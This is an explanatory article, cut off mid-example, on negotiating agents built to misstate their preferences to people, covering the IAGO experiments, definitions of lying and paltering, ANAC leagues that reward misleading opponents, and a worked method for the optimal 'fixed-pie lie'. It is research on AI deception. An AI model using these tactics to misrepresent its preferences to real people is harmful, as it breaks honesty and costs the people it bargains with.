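# Negotiating agents that misrepresent their preferences to people

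## Bargaining over several issues, and the agents built to bargain with people

An automated negotiating agent is a computer program that trades offers with another party until the two agree or time runs out. Most research on these programs has them negotiate with each other, but a smaller body of work, going back to the 1980s, has them negotiate with people. Unlike most programs, people talk, have moods, care about fairness, and are somewhat inclined to believe what the other side says it wants. A few designers built agents that exploited this inclination by stating false preferences or misstating the worst deal they could accept, and measured how much the agents gained by doing so. Whether an agent can gain from such a falsehood depends on how the bargaining task is set up.

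### Four items and two sets of values

The usual set-up is the multi-issue bargaining task, in which two sides divide several kinds of item and each side knows only what the items are worth to itself. Gratch, DeVault and colleagues (2015), in *Negotiation as a Challenge Problem for Virtual Humans*, call it a de facto standard in both the social and the computer sciences, because a designer can produce very different situations by changing a handful of numbers. Mell and Gratch (2017), in *Grumpy & Pinocchio*, used a version with four items and five units of each:

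| Item (five units of each) | Points per unit to the person | Points per unit to the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Shipments of spices | 4 | 1 |
| Shipments of bananas | 3 | 2 |
| Bars of gold | 2 | 3 |
| Bars of iron | 1 | 4 |

The numbers in each column are that side's preference weights. Points add up, so two shipments of spices are worth 8 points to the person, and a side that took everything would score 50. Each item can be split six ways, with the person getting from zero to five units, which makes 1,296 possible complete deals.

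Many people would start by trying to split everything evenly. Five units can't be halved, but if the person takes three spices, two bananas, two gold and three iron, and the agent takes the rest, each side scores exactly 25. Both can do better by swapping. If the person trades a bar of iron, worth 1 point to them, for a shipment of spices, worth 4, they gain 3 points. The agent also gains 3, because the spices were worth 1 to it and the iron is worth 4. If they keep swapping for as long as both gain, the person ends up with all the spices and bananas, the agent ends up with all the gold and iron, and each scores 35.

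Joint value is the sum of the two sides' true points. It was 50 at the even split and is 70 after the swaps. The 20 extra points are the task's integrative potential, which exists only because the two sides care most about different things. Trading in the wrong direction lowers joint value. If each side ended up with the two items it wanted least, each would have 15 points.

A deal lies on the Pareto frontier when neither side can do better unless the other does worse. In this task, one can trace the frontier by starting with the person owning everything (50 points to 0) and having them give up the items they value least first. Giving up all the iron loses the person 5 points and gains the agent 20, so the score becomes 45 to 20. Giving up the gold as well makes it 35 to 35, then the bananas 20 to 45, and finally the spices 0 to 50. The even split, at 25 to 25, is well inside the frontier.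 The frontier doesn't show which deal is fair, since it includes both 45 to 20 and 35 to 35, and each side prefers the end that favors it. Researchers still use the frontier to score bargaining between people and AI. *From Overload to Convergence* (2026) used the distance from it to measure how much value people missed when they negotiated a lease with an AI landlord over one, three, five or seven issues.

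Two more numbers matter. The disagreement payoff is what a side receives if there is no deal; the negotiation literature calls it the BATNA, for "best alternative to a negotiated agreement". Mell and Gratch set it at 4 points for each side, told each player only its own, and so made failure very expensive: 8 points between the two of them, against a possible 70. The reservation value is the worst deal a side would still accept. For a player who cares about nothing but points, the two nearly coincide, and 5 points beat 4. People are often not like that. Someone who would sooner walk away with 4 than accept an insulting 12 has a reservation value above 12, whatever the rules pay for failure. Jonker, Aydoğan and colleagues (2017), in *Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC)*, point out why a private walk-away point matters: even an opponent who has correctly estimated most of a negotiator's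 preferences remains unsure when that negotiator will leave. (They use "reservation value" for the outside option itself, so the two terms blur in the competition literature.)

### Why honesty helps, and whom it exposes

The person in this task sees only their own column of the table. If the agent's hidden column were identical, the two sides' points would add up to 50 in all 1,296 deals, so one side could gain only what the other lost. Negotiation researchers call this a distributive task. The person can't tell from their own column whether they are in that task or the one in which 70 points are available. They can learn this only from the agent's statements or its pattern of offers.

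Left to guess, people tend to guess wrong. Gratch and colleagues describe the fixed-pie bias, the habit among inexpert negotiators of assuming that the other side wants exactly what they want. A person who believes this has no reason to ask what the agent would like in return for the spices, and will probably haggle over each item and settle somewhere near 25. (The same belief makes the fixed-pie lie, an agent's false claim to share the person's priorities, easy to swallow.)

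One side therefore has to say something true about its preferences, but whoever does so first gives the other an advantage. Suppose the person truthfully tells the agent that spices come first and bananas second, and the agent reveals nothing in return. The agent can then offer the person all five shipments of spices and two of bananas. The person gets all of their first choice and 26 of the 50 points available, while the agent gets 41 without having lied. The deal is also on the Pareto frontier, so no later swap can help one side without hurting the other.

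*The Information Dilemma in Negotiations* describes the general problem that revealing priorities makes more efficient agreements possible, but the other negotiator may exploit the information. Mell and Gratch use two older terms from the psychologist Harold Kelley. The "dilemma of honesty" is how much of the truth about oneself to reveal, and the "dilemma of trust" is how much of what the other side says to believe.

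Chawla and Lucas (2020) describe Pilot, an agent that presses people to share some preferences before it will discuss any offers. They based this approach on earlier competition results, in which people had mostly told the truth and made few offers. Pilot answered direct questions about its preferences honestly but volunteered nothing.

According to Gratch and colleagues, players often miss the efficient agreements even when both columns of the table are public.

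### What a person sees and does on IAGO

Much of the evidence on lying agents comes from IAGO (Interactive Arbitration Guide Online), software built by Johnathan Mell and Jonathan Gratch at the University of Southern California. A person bargains with a programmed agent on a web page, which shows the items, a grid for dividing them, a chat log and the agent's animated face. In the 2017 experiment, the agent introduced himself as an artificial intelligence named Brad.

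Older platforms mostly required complete offers, often in strict alternation. Mell and Gratch (2016), in *IAGO*, the short paper that introduced the platform, observed that people rarely bargain like that. They settle an item or two, leave the others open, and do not regard themselves as bound until late on. IAGO therefore accepts partial offers, in which some items stay undecided, and either side can act at any moment. A player may go back on an earlier agreement without formal penalty, since the only binding act is for both sides to accept the same complete division. A scrolling window keeps the history of offers in view. (The sample agent in that first demonstration already used a fixed-pie lie.)

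The person communicates with the agent through menus and buttons. One menu holds set phrases, thirteen in the version that IAGO's developer tutorial describes, ranging from pleas for a deal that suits both sides to "Accept this or there will be consequences". Another lets the person state or ask about preferences using any of five relations (more than, less than, equal to, best, least). For example, the person can tell the agent "I like the bars of iron more than the shipments of bananas" or ask whether it likes spices best. Buttons send emotional expressions such as anger or happiness.

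The agent works under looser rules. Its designer can write any reply, set the delay before the agent sends it, and make the agent's face smile or scowl as it does so. IAGO does not read the person's real emotions, and the agent's face need not match any internal state. *The Effects of Experience on Deception in Human-Agent Negotiation* (Mell, Lucas and colleagues, 2020) describes two agents that respond differently when a player picks the phrase "Your offer sucks!" The agent called Pinocchio apologises and asks which items matter to the player, while the one called Grumpy answers, "Well, so does your face!"

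Menus leave out much of ordinary negotiation. *Towards Emotion-Aware Agents For Negotiation Dialogues* (2021) argues that they hinder the study of persuasion and reduce emotion to emoticons and stock sentences. But they make lying much easier to study, because a preference statement chosen from a menu has an exact meaning, and a program can check it against the participant's true point values, which the experimenter knows. IAGO's logs include the number of times each participant misstated a preference, which would be much harder to count in free text.

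A session lasts up to ten minutes, with a warning when one minute remains. If time runs out before both sides accept a complete division, each gets its disagreement payoff.

Mell and Gratch recruited 196 people for their 2017 experiment through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small online tasks for money. All were adult native English speakers living in the United States. They completed a short survey and a visual tutorial, then had to answer questions showing that they understood the game. The software then randomly assigned each person to one of four agents. Pay was near the going rate for the site. Each point scored also bought one ticket in a lottery for $10 bonuses, which gave players a weak reason to want more points. Someone who settled for 25 points instead of 35 got ten fewer lottery tickets. This weak incentive may affect any result from this platform about how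 hard people bargain or how closely they check what an agent tells them.

The four agents in that experiment never lied, but they differed in tone and openness. Two of them, Pinocchio and Grumpy, answered direct questions about their preferences. The other two refused, and disclosed a preference only in exchange for one from the person. Joint value was about a third of a standard deviation lower with the secretive agents, and both the people and the agents scored fewer points. People also sent these agents more messages, and more of the negotiations ran out of time. Mell and Gratch suggest that the loss may come from these timeouts, which left the person and the agent with 8 points between them, more than from worse deals. The secretive agents were not significantly more or less likely to outscore their partners.

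### Why anyone built them, and the league of 2017

The most common reason for building agents that bargain with people was teaching. Negotiation students learn by role-playing, and Gratch and colleagues note that a semester-long course may have time for only a few such exercises, in which beginners practise on each other. A program can play the same difficult partner as often as a student likes. It is also cheap compared with the five-day seminar at an American business school that Mell and Gratch priced at $11,000. Psychologists found this consistency useful too, because an agent can play the experimenter's accomplice and treat every participant the same way. Another reason was to develop agents that could bargain on someone's behalf. Lin and Kraus, in *Automated Negotiations*, a review of agents tested against people, list assisting human negotiators and sometimes replacing them among the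 aims, along with training. They also explain why a program that does well against other programs may not do well against people. People do not reliably maximise their expected gains, and they care about fairness and reciprocity, so a strategy that is optimal against a perfectly rational opponent may not be the best one against them.

The yearly Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC) began in 2010, and for its first seven years programs negotiated only with other programs. Jonker and colleagues' overview of the contests from 2010 to 2017 lists human opponents for only one, the Human-Agent League, which was added in 2017 and run on IAGO. The published rules (ANAC, 2016) included an example table with the same points as the one above, with oil, iron, lumber and foodstuffs as the items. Each submitted agent would face 25 human opponents, none of whom would face a second agent. One prize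 was for the highest score and another was for likeability, which organisers judged from a questionnaire after the game.

The organisers kept the contest's task secret until entrants had submitted their agents. *Results of the First Annual Human-Agent League* (Mell, Gratch and colleagues, 2018) describes the task as only partly integrative. The two sides divided four items, in quantities of three, two, six and three. Both gained most from the six-unit item, but they had different preferences over the two items that came in threes. Entrants received the code of the truthful Pinocchio agent to build on, and the organisers used the same agent as the baseline for comparing scores. The contest did not prohibit agents from lying about their preferences, and one entrant submitted a program named LyingAgent.

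The league ran on IAGO until 2022 and returned as a pilot in 2025. ANAC's *Call for Submissions* (2026) moved it to a new web interface, where agents send free text with their offers. Entrants may build these agents by writing prompts for a large language model.

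## What counts as misrepresenting a preference

An IAGO agent that values iron at 4 points and spices at 1 can mislead a person about its preferences by saying that it likes spices best. It can also mislead them by refusing to answer, giving a true but irrelevant reply, opening with a demand for nearly everything, or scowling at an offer that suits it. People might call any of these dishonest, but they work in different ways, and an experimenter who wants to know what an agent gains by lying has to distinguish them.

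### Lies, deception and damage

Sobel (2020), in *Lying and Deception in Games*, defines lying for a game in which a sender knows a fact that the receiver doesn't. Here the fact is the agent's true ranking of four items, from most to least preferred: iron, gold, bananas, spices. Four items have 24 possible rankings, and a statement with an accepted meaning picks out a set of them. The statement is a lie if the true ranking is outside that set. "I like spices best" is a lie because it fits only the six rankings that put spices first. "I like gold more than bananas" is true because the true ranking is among the twelve it fits. It is not "the whole truth", however, which Sobel defines as a statement that fits only the true ranking. Whether a statement is a lie doesn't depend on what the speaker hopes to achieve or whether anyone believes it.

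Deception does depend on what the receiver comes to believe. Suppose a person with the fixed-pie bias starts out 70% sure that the agent's favourite is spices and gives each of the other items 10%. If the agent names iron and the person believes it, iron goes to 100%. If the agent names spices, iron drops to zero. If the agent stays silent, iron remains at 10%. Sobel calls a message *m* deceptive if the sender could have sent another message, *n*, that gave the truth some chance, and

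belief after *m* = *p* × (belief after *n*) + (1 − *p*) × *ρ*, with 0 ≤ *p* < 1,

where *ρ* is a belief that gives the truth no chance at all. The belief after *m* is thus a diluted version of a better one that the sender could have produced. The claim about spices meets this condition with *p* = 0. Silence meets it too, with *p* = 0.1.

Many people would hesitate to call silence deceptive. Sobel discusses an alternative that compares the receiver's belief after the message with their belief before it. By that test only the false claim deceives, since silence leaves the person no worse informed than before. He rejects the alternative, partly because it can count a message as deceptive even when the receiver would have believed the same thing whatever the sender said. For bargaining agents, however, the earlier belief is a more useful baseline. Nearly every agent holds something back, so if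 we called that deception, the term wouldn't distinguish an agent that states false weights from the rest. Misrepresentation is then a statement or signal that gives the other side a false belief about one's preferences or reservation value, while withholding is declining to reveal a preference without stating a false one.

Silence can also misrepresent a preference, rather than just withhold it, when both sides know a rule that gives silence a meaning. *The Ditmarsch Tale of Wonders* (2011), a paper on the logic of lying, uses the muddy children puzzle, in which any child who knows that they are muddy must step forward. A child who knows and stays put falsely signals that they don't know. IAGO has no such rule, so an agent that stays silent there only withholds information.

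Sobel's third term is damage. A message damages the receiver if another message would have led them to a better decision. A false claim that the person ignores is still a lie but does no damage. In a task with integrative potential, the damage to the person need not equal the agent's gain, so an experiment has to measure both.

### Merlin and Rumple

The two secretive agents in the 2017 experiment by Mell and Gratch, Merlin and Rumple, are withholders. What they do disclose is true: if a person reveals a favourite item, the agent reveals its own at once. Pinocchio and Grumpy repay disclosures in the same way, so the open and the secretive agents differ only in how they treat direct questions. The second factor in the design was tone:

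| | Answers direct questions | Discloses only in exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Friendly | Pinocchio | Merlin |
| Hostile | Grumpy | Rumple |

Friendly agents smiled at good offers and looked sad at poor ones, while hostile agents kept a blank face at good offers and showed anger at poor ones. All four agents used the same rules for offers. They accepted any proposal that gained them points, unless it gained the person at least four points more than it gained them. They applied the same test to the division as a whole.

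Negotiations with Merlin and Rumple timed out more often (p = 0.014). Joint value fell by 0.352 standard deviations (p = 0.016), with people's scores falling by 0.375 and the agents' by 0.314. The number of messages changed more, rising by 0.517 standard deviations. This was partly because a person had to disclose a preference to learn one, but a difference of 0.303 remained after Mell and Gratch excluded preference statements.

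The agents' design makes it unlikely that value was lost because they misjudged the person's preferences. Each agent kept a list of the rankings that the person's statements had not yet ruled out, and acted on whichever remaining one was best for itself. Before the person had said anything, this rule would have picked the exact opposite of the agent's own ranking, which was correct in this task, so Merlin began with an accurate picture of the person. The people knew less about Merlin than they would have known about Pinocchio, and they used up their time trying to find out. This fits the explanation Mell and Gratch favour, that the value was lost through timeouts.

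The evidence is moderate. The result for joint value comes from one of more than a dozen tests in the paper, and Mell and Gratch report no correction for multiple tests. They also conclude that Rumple increased joint value, which is hard to reconcile with their finding that secretive agents reduced it.

Hostile agents outscored their partners more often than friendly agents did (p = 0.011), and Pinocchio was the only agent that scored lower than its partners on average. Overall, the agents won 30 of the 196 negotiations and lost 26. The other 140 were apparently draws, which would include every timeout, since both sides received 4 points when time ran out.

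The right comparison for measuring the gain from lying is the honest baseline, the result that the same agent would have got by telling the truth. Pinocchio comes closer to that baseline than Merlin does. An agent that lies answers every question, so it may avoid the stalling that Merlin and Rumple provoked. Compared with Merlin, it could look successful even if nobody believed its lies, because Merlin does worse than an open agent.

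### True statements, high demands and angry faces

An agent can also mislead without saying anything false. *Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017) studies paltering, the use of true statements to create a false impression. In one example, a seller who expects no sales growth next year is asked about next year and truthfully replies that sales have grown consistently for the last ten years. The paper distinguishes paltering from a lie by commission, which is a false statement, and from a lie by omission, in which the speaker lets a mistaken belief stand.

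Paltering, or misleading someone with true statements, appears to be common. Of 184 executives on a negotiation course, 52% told Rogers and colleagues that they paltered in some or most of their negotiations, and 21% said the same of outright false statements. In a further experiment, 550 people imagined selling a used car that had twice failed to start to a buyer who asked whether it had ever had problems. Some participants could choose between the truth and a flat denial, others between the truth and a remark about how well the car had started in the cold. The denial had an 80% chance of earning them a $1 bonus, the palter 60% and the truth 30%. Even though the denial was more likely to earn the bonus, only 55% of those offered it chose it, compared with 71% of those offered the palter. Once the people who had been misled learned the truth, they judged palterers about as harshly as liars.

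Paltering about one's preferences counts as misrepresentation, although it is not a lie, because the listener ends up with a false belief. On IAGO, an agent that likes iron best could palter by answering a question about iron with "I like the bars of gold more than the shipments of spices". That is true, but a person could easily conclude that gold is its favourite. *AI Deception* (2023), a survey, describes an actual case from *Hoodwinked*, a game in which a hidden killer tries to avoid detection. Language-model players killed a character and then remarked how sad the death was. The remark wasn't false, but such remarks made other players less likely to identify the killer.

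A statement can also be false without misleading anyone. Sobel gives the example of sellers' inflated claims, or "puffery", which buyers expect and discount. IAGO's menu includes the phrase "This is the very best offer possible", which people can pick whether or not they have a better offer in reserve. Pinocchio accepts preference statements at face value, but it responds to this phrase by saying it would still like a more even split.

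Opening offers are harder to classify. A demand for nearly everything has no agreed meaning beyond "I would take this", and that much is true. Rogers and colleagues cite an older list of questionable tactics which puts high demands in a category of their own, apart from misrepresentation and bluffing. The sample agent BOANeg, described in ANAC's *ANL 2026 League Tutorial*, illustrates the ordinary case. It lowers its demands as the deadline approaches, and nothing in that rule disguises which items it values. (Agents can be tough and honest at once, and experimenters have tested some against people.)

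What an agent asks for can mislead even when the amount doesn't. If the agent that values spices least keeps asking for them, an observer will conclude that it wants them. Many programs draw this inference automatically. *ChargingBoul* (2025) describes an agent that updates its estimate of its opponent's preferences with every bid it receives, based on how often the opponent asks for each thing. Repeated misleading requests would distort that estimate even if the opponent never said anything false. Similarly, Sobel argues that a large bet on a weak hand in poker is a bluff but not a lie, because a bet isn't a statement in a language.

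The scowls and smiles of IAGO agents have no feelings behind them. *The Parasitic Nature of Social AI* describes the philosopher John Danaher's distinction between robots that deceive about the outside world, robots that give signs of an inner state, and robots that conceal something about themselves. *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors* reports that researchers disagree about whether an emotional display without feeling deceives anyone. For preferences, the useful test is what a person would infer about the offer from the display. Rumple scowls when an offer is poor for Rumple, so a person who infers from the scowl that the offer is bad for the agent is correct. If Rumple scowled at an offer that was generous to it, the scowl would misrepresent its preferences.

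### Counting false statements and measuring false beliefs

An experimenter can measure misrepresentation by counting false statements, and IAGO's logs include this count for its human players. When negotiators write free text, someone has to judge what they are claiming. *PieArena* (2026), a test of language-model negotiators, includes instructions for a judge that checks transcripts against each side's private briefing.

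Counting false statements misses palters and misleading offers, and it includes slips, because the log records a misreading of the screen and a lie in the same way. The agents' own check is weaker still. If a person says that spices are their favourite and later that they prefer gold to spices, Pinocchio points out the contradiction, but a person who tells one consistent false story passes.

The other approach is to measure what the opponent ends up believing. ANAC did this in its 2026 Automated Negotiation League, where programs bargain only with other programs. The call for participation, *Automated Negotiation League (ANL) 2026* (2026), asked for agents that mislead their opponents while still getting good deals. In its example, Anna and Bart are dividing a basket of fruit. Anna likes cherries best, then apples, then bananas, and Bart likes bananas best and cherries least. If both are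 honest, Anna might get the cherries, Bart the bananas, and each half the apples. If Anna pretends to love bananas too, she can "give up" the bananas and ask for all the apples and cherries in return.

Agents in the league can't say any of this. They can only make an offer, accept one or walk away, so any misleading has to happen through offers. At the end, agent A's score against agent B is

(*u*<sub>A</sub>(*o*) − *r*<sub>A</sub>) / (max *u*<sub>A</sub> − *r*<sub>A</sub>) + *τ*(A) / (*τ*(A) + *τ*(B)).

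The first term is A's gain from the deal *o* over what it would get with no deal (*r*<sub>A</sub>), as a share of the most it could have gained. The second term is A's part of one extra point, which the two agents split. Each agent keeps an estimate of how the other values every possible deal, and *τ*(A) is the accuracy of A's estimate of B. The organisers measure accuracy with Kendall's rank correlation between the estimate and the true values, which is 1 if the estimate puts every pair of deals in the right order and −1 if it reverses every pair. They then rescale it to run from 0 to 1. A therefore gains by estimating B's preferences accurately and by misleading B about its own. An agent that supplies no estimate gets none of the extra point.

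In the fruit basket example, let the cherries, apples and bananas be worth 3, 2 and 1 points to Anna, and let the correlation cover only the eight divisions that keep each kind of fruit whole. If Bart comes to believe that her values are exactly reversed, the ranking he attributes to her still has a correlation of 0.52 with her true one, because she prefers more fruit to less in both. Rescaled, that is 0.76. If Anna's picture of Bart is perfect, she gets 1/1.76, or 0.57, of the extra point, compared with 0.50 if both had read each other perfectly. She gains more from the better deal, which raises her fruit from 4 points to 5 out of a possible 6 and adds 0.17 to the first term if she would get nothing without a deal. Where agents choose among options instead of sharing out goods, as in the league's laptop and car scenarios, the correlation can fall much further, and fooling the opponent adds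 more to an agent's score.

ANAC's rule measures how wrong the opponent is, whatever the cause. One of the sample agents in ANAC's tutorial assumes that its opponent's values are the inverse of its own, an error known as the fixed-pie bias. Offers don't change this assumption, so by Sobel's definition no opponent can deceive the agent, but an opponent still benefits from the agent's errors without trying to mislead it. A measure of deception would compare the agent's estimate with the one it would have formed against an honest opponent. The leaderboard of about forty agents on ANAC's *Automated Negotiation League* (2026) page also can't show how much misleading helped, because it gives each agent a single total for deals and misleading together.

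The difficulty is greater with human opponents. Organisers can read a program's estimate of what the agent wants, but a researcher has to ask people what they think it wants or infer this from the offers they make.

### Can a scripted agent lie?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* lists four conditions in the traditional definition of lying: the speaker makes a statement, believes it to be false, addresses it to someone else, and intends that person to believe it. A scripted agent makes statements and addresses them to someone, but it is hard to see how a few hundred lines of rules could believe or intend anything, so such an agent can't lie under this definition.

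The objection has some support in ordinary usage. Sobel describes a study by Coleman and Kay, who asked people to rate eight stories that varied in whether a statement was false, whether the speaker thought it was false, and whether the speaker meant to deceive. The four stories that people most often called lies were the ones in which the speaker thought the statement was false.

One reply is that the designer has the beliefs and intentions that the program lacks. Someone who writes an agent to claim a false favourite means the person to believe it, much as the writer of a dishonest letter means the reader to believe it. Unlike the letter writer, though, entrants in the 2017 Human-Agent League didn't know the point values when they submitted their agents, so they couldn't have believed that any particular sentence was false. A designer could still intend a rule that would produce false sentences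 whenever the truth was inconvenient. That seems enough to blame the designer and to call the agent's statements deliberate.

Another reply is to define belief in a way that applies to programs. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) adopts a behavioural test from Ward and colleagues, under which an agent believes something if it acts as though it had observed it to be true, and would act differently if it had observed it to be false. An experimenter can run this test on an IAGO agent by editing its table of points. If the agent starts to hold out for spices once spices are worth 4, its offers depend on the table, and by this test it believes what the table contains. A claim that contradicts the table then contradicts its belief. *The formal-logical characterisation of lies, deception, and associated notions* (2016) describes a similar approach for software agents, in which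 lying means adding statements to a stored set of beliefs when the agent takes at least some of those statements to be false.

Another definition ignores the agent's beliefs and looks at the effect on the listener. *AI Deception* proposes that behaviour is deceptive if it consistently causes others to form false beliefs and thereby serves the agent's goals. This suits bargaining experiments, where the experimenter knows the true weights and can observe the score. It is also broader than a definition based on the designer's intent. If a programming error made an agent announce the wrong favourite, and this happened to win it points, the agent would count as deceptive although nobody had meant it to deceive.

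The choice of definition hardly matters for the agents scripted to lie on IAGO, because the designer intended the lie, it contradicts the agent's payoff table, and a person who believes it is misinformed. The choice matters more for agents that learn to misstate their preferences without being given false lines. No designer intended those misstatements, so the only evidence is the agent's behaviour and its effect on the listener.

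## The fixed-pie lie, or claiming to want what the other side wants

The best-documented lie told by bargaining agents began as a human tactic. Two people sometimes want the same thing without knowing it. Suppose an employer and a new recruit would both like her to start in June. If she discovers this first, she can claim to prefer September, then agree to June in return for a higher salary. O'Connor and Carnevale (1997) studied this tactic in *A nasty but effective negotiation strategy*, using a laboratory simulation in which participants used it in 28% of negotiations. They used it more when they were pursuing their own gain, and less when both sides had realised that their interests coincided.

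People who used the tactic did well, but O'Connor and Carnevale found that negotiators' aspirations predicted these results better than how accurately they had read the other side. Some of the apparent gain from lying may therefore have come from aiming high. Some participants stated a false preference, while others withheld their real one when the other side happened to offer what they wanted, and let it pass as a concession. The 28% appears to cover both groups, and if it does, false claims were rarer than the figure suggests.

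The tactic also works with an issue that one side doesn't care about. In *Loose with the truth*, Olekalns and Smith (2007) gave negotiators an occasion to lie by including an issue that had no value for one party. Deception increased when negotiators saw the other party as benevolent and trustworthy. INSEAD Knowledge describes a similar experiment by Olekalns, Kulik and Chew, in which 120 people role-played negotiations over a nine-issue employment contract. The experimenters told employers and employees separately that a particular issue would earn them no points.

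### Why people believe it

A false claim to want what the other side wants fits what people already assume. Thompson and Hastie (1990), in *Social perception in negotiation*, found that a substantial number of negotiators failed to notice even completely compatible interests, and settled for worse agreements as a result. In a second paper, *Judgment tasks and biases in negotiation*, they found that people entered negotiations with the fixed-pie bias, whether it was measured by numerical estimates, rating scales or what people said while thinking aloud.

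Many of these negotiators became less biased as they bargained, and those who saw the potential for joint gains did better. So the person's mistake might not have lasted without the lie. By claiming to share the person's priorities, the agent seems to confirm a bias that it would help to correct if it stated its preferences honestly.

The bias also appears to be stronger when people negotiate with a single counterpart, as they always do on IAGO. Kern, Brett and colleagues (2020), in *The "fixed" pie perception and strategy in dyadic versus multiparty negotiations*, found that people in two-party negotiations held stronger fixed-pie perceptions than people in larger ones.

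### Six pieces of fruit

Gratch, Nazari and Johnson (2016), in *The Misrepresentation Game*, illustrate the lie with a man and a woman dividing three apples and three oranges. He values each piece of fruit at $5, while she values each apple at $10 and the oranges at nothing. If they can't agree, neither gets any fruit.

If both are honest, she can take two apples and leave him one apple and all the oranges. Each then has $20, and no swap would help one without hurting the other. Suppose instead that she claims to like all the fruit equally, as he does. He now thinks the fruit is worth $30 to each of them, so $15 each seems fair. She proposes to take the apples and leave him the oranges. By her account each gets $15, but her share is actually worth $30 to her.

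Joint value has gone up from $40 to $45 because the third apple moved from someone who valued it at $5 to someone who values it at $10. An experimenter who recorded only joint value would score the lie as an improvement. The harm is in how the value was divided, since she gained $10 and he lost $5. He may not notice, because someone with the fixed-pie bias would have expected $15 from the start.

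Gratch and colleagues trace this trick to O'Connor and Carnevale, but it is closer to the situation Olekalns and Smith set up, because she is indifferent to what she gives away.

### Searching for the best lie

Gratch and colleagues turned the trick into a mathematical problem, which they call the misrepresentation game. A player has to learn the other side's preferences while revealing nothing true about their own. The player then has to find the false preferences that earn them the most while the other side still believes the deal is fair and efficient. A deal is fair if the two sides' payoffs are as equal as possible, a principle taken from the economist Ehud Kalai, and efficient if it appears to be on the Pareto frontier.

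When the agent already knows the person's preferences, it has to solve one optimisation problem inside another. Let *a*<sub>i</sub> be the agent's true weight for item *i*, *ā*<sub>i</sub> the false weight it claims and *b*<sub>i</sub> the person's true weight. There are *L*<sub>i</sub> units of the item, of which the agent gets *x*<sub>i</sub> and the person *y*<sub>i</sub>. The outer problem is to choose the false weights that

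maximise Σ *a*<sub>i</sub>*x*<sub>i</sub>,

where the amounts *x*<sub>i</sub> come from the inner problem:

maximise Σ *ā*<sub>i</sub>*x*<sub>i</sub>, subject to Σ *ā*<sub>i</sub>*x*<sub>i</sub> ≤ Σ *b*<sub>i</sub>*y*<sub>i</sub> and *x*<sub>i</sub> + *y*<sub>i</sub> ≤ *L*<sub>i</sub>, with no negative amounts.

The inner problem finds the deal that two fair-minded negotiators would reach if the false weights were true. Its first condition, the fairness constraint, is that the agent may not appear to get more than the person. The outer problem compares possible lies by what each resulting deal is really worth to the agent.

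Under the ranking assumption, both sides' weights, true and false, must be the numbers from 1 to *N* in some order, where *N* is the number of items. This allows the agent to lie about which items it prefers but not about how much it values them. Gratch and colleagues justify the assumption partly on the grounds that people can easily say they like one thing more than another but find it hard to say by how much.

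The ranking assumption also rules out a cruder lie. Without it, the woman in the fruit example could claim that every piece of fruit was worth only $1 to her. A deal that equalised their apparent payoffs would then give her five of the six pieces, since five pieces at $1 match one piece at $5. She would get more fruit by claiming to value it less. Gratch and colleagues note that anyone who drops the assumption will need some other limit on lying to exclude such degenerate solutions.

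Nguyen, a collaborator of Gratch and colleagues, proved that a standard technique, mixed integer linear programming, can solve the two-level problem. Nguyen also proved that if every item comes in equal quantities, the best lie is to claim the same ranking as the other side. Gratch and colleagues call this rule the fixed-pie-lie heuristic.

### Four items again

The negotiation in Mell and Gratch's experiment meets these conditions. It has five units each of spices, bananas, gold and iron, with weights from 1 to 4, and honest trading gives each side 35 points.

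Now suppose the agent claims the person's own ranking, with spices worth 4 points to it and iron worth 1. The total appears to be fixed at 50, and the person will accept any division in which the agent doesn't seem to come out ahead. The agent does best by asking for the items whose claimed value is lowest relative to their true value. All the iron appears to be worth 5 points to the agent but is worth 20. All the gold appears to be worth 10 but is worth 15, and three shipments of bananas appear to be worth 9 but are worth 6. The agent therefore appears to get 24 points but gets 41. The person gets all five shipments of spices and two of bananas, which are worth 26.

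So the person believes they have won by two points. If the agent insisted on a division that looked exactly equal, at 25 each, it could get at most 40. Because units can't be split, the agent gets one more point by letting the person appear to win.

Measured against the honest baseline of 35, the lie gains the agent 6 points and costs the person 9. Joint value falls from 70 to 67, because three shipments of bananas have gone to the side that values them less. This is the opposite of what happened with the fruit, so a change in joint value is a poor guide to whether someone has lied. The choice of baseline also matters a good deal. Compared with an even split of every item, which gives each side 25, the agent would appear to have gained 16 points by lying, but it could have had 10 of those honestly. (An honest agent facing a real person might not reach 35, since people often overlook efficient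 deals.)

An agent that withheld its preferences could propose the same division, but the lie gives the person a reason to accept it. Someone who knows nothing about the agent's values may well wonder why it wants thirteen units and is offering seven. If they believed the lie, they would think the agent was asking for more units because it was giving up all of its favourite item.

None of the other 23 rankings that the agent could claim would get it more than 41 points in a division that looked fair, and most would get it less. To see why copying works so well, suppose the agent claims to like spices best, then gold, bananas and iron. The same division now appears to give each side 26 points, but the person can see a trade that seems to help both. If they gave the agent two shipments of spices for its three shipments of bananas, they would gain 1 point and the agent would appear to gain 2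 but actually lose 4. The agent would need an excuse to refuse a trade that its own statements made attractive. If it claims exactly the person's ranking, no such trade exists. Whatever one side appears to gain, the other appears to lose, so every complete division looks efficient and the agent can propose whichever fair-looking one it likes best.

Nguyen's proof requires equal quantities of each item. Without them, copying the other side's preferences can leave the agent worse off. Suppose there are one apple and four oranges. The agent gets 2 points for an apple and 1 for an orange, while the person gets 1 and 2. If both are honest, the agent can take the apple and two oranges, leaving the person two oranges, and each gets 4 points. If the agent claims the person's ranking, that division looks like 5 to 4 in its favour, because pretending to prize the plentiful oranges makes its share look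 larger than it is. The best it can now get without seeming greedy is the apple and one orange, worth 3 points. The proof also doesn't cover the task in the 2017 Human-Agent League, which had quantities of three, two, six and three. Gratch and colleagues think the heuristic applies to a wider range of tasks, but for those it is a rule of thumb.

They also compared lying with honesty for every pair of rankings over five items, with one unit of each item. There are 14,400 such pairs, which reduce to 120 distinct problems when the items are relabelled. When the two sides could split items into any fractions, lying earned the liar more points than honesty in every case except where the rankings were identical and the pie was in fact fixed. When each item had to go whole to one side, lying sometimes gained nothing but never lowered the liar's score. With divisible items, the other side always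 got 7.5 points, half of the 15 they believed were available. If the rankings were exact opposites, for example, honesty would give each side 10.5 points, while lying would give the liar 12.75 and the other side 7.5.

### Learning the person's ranking first

An agent has to learn a person's ranking before it can copy it. People usually reveal their preferences in conversation, so Gratch and colleagues had their agent ask about two items at a time, with questions such as "Do you like apples better than oranges?" The agent chose its questions using a method that Lu and Boutilier had developed for voting. The method is based on regret, the amount the agent would lose by acting on a wrong guess.

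They give an example with one pear, one banana and one apple. The agent likes pears best, then bananas, then apples. The person has said that they prefer apples to bananas, which leaves three possible rankings:

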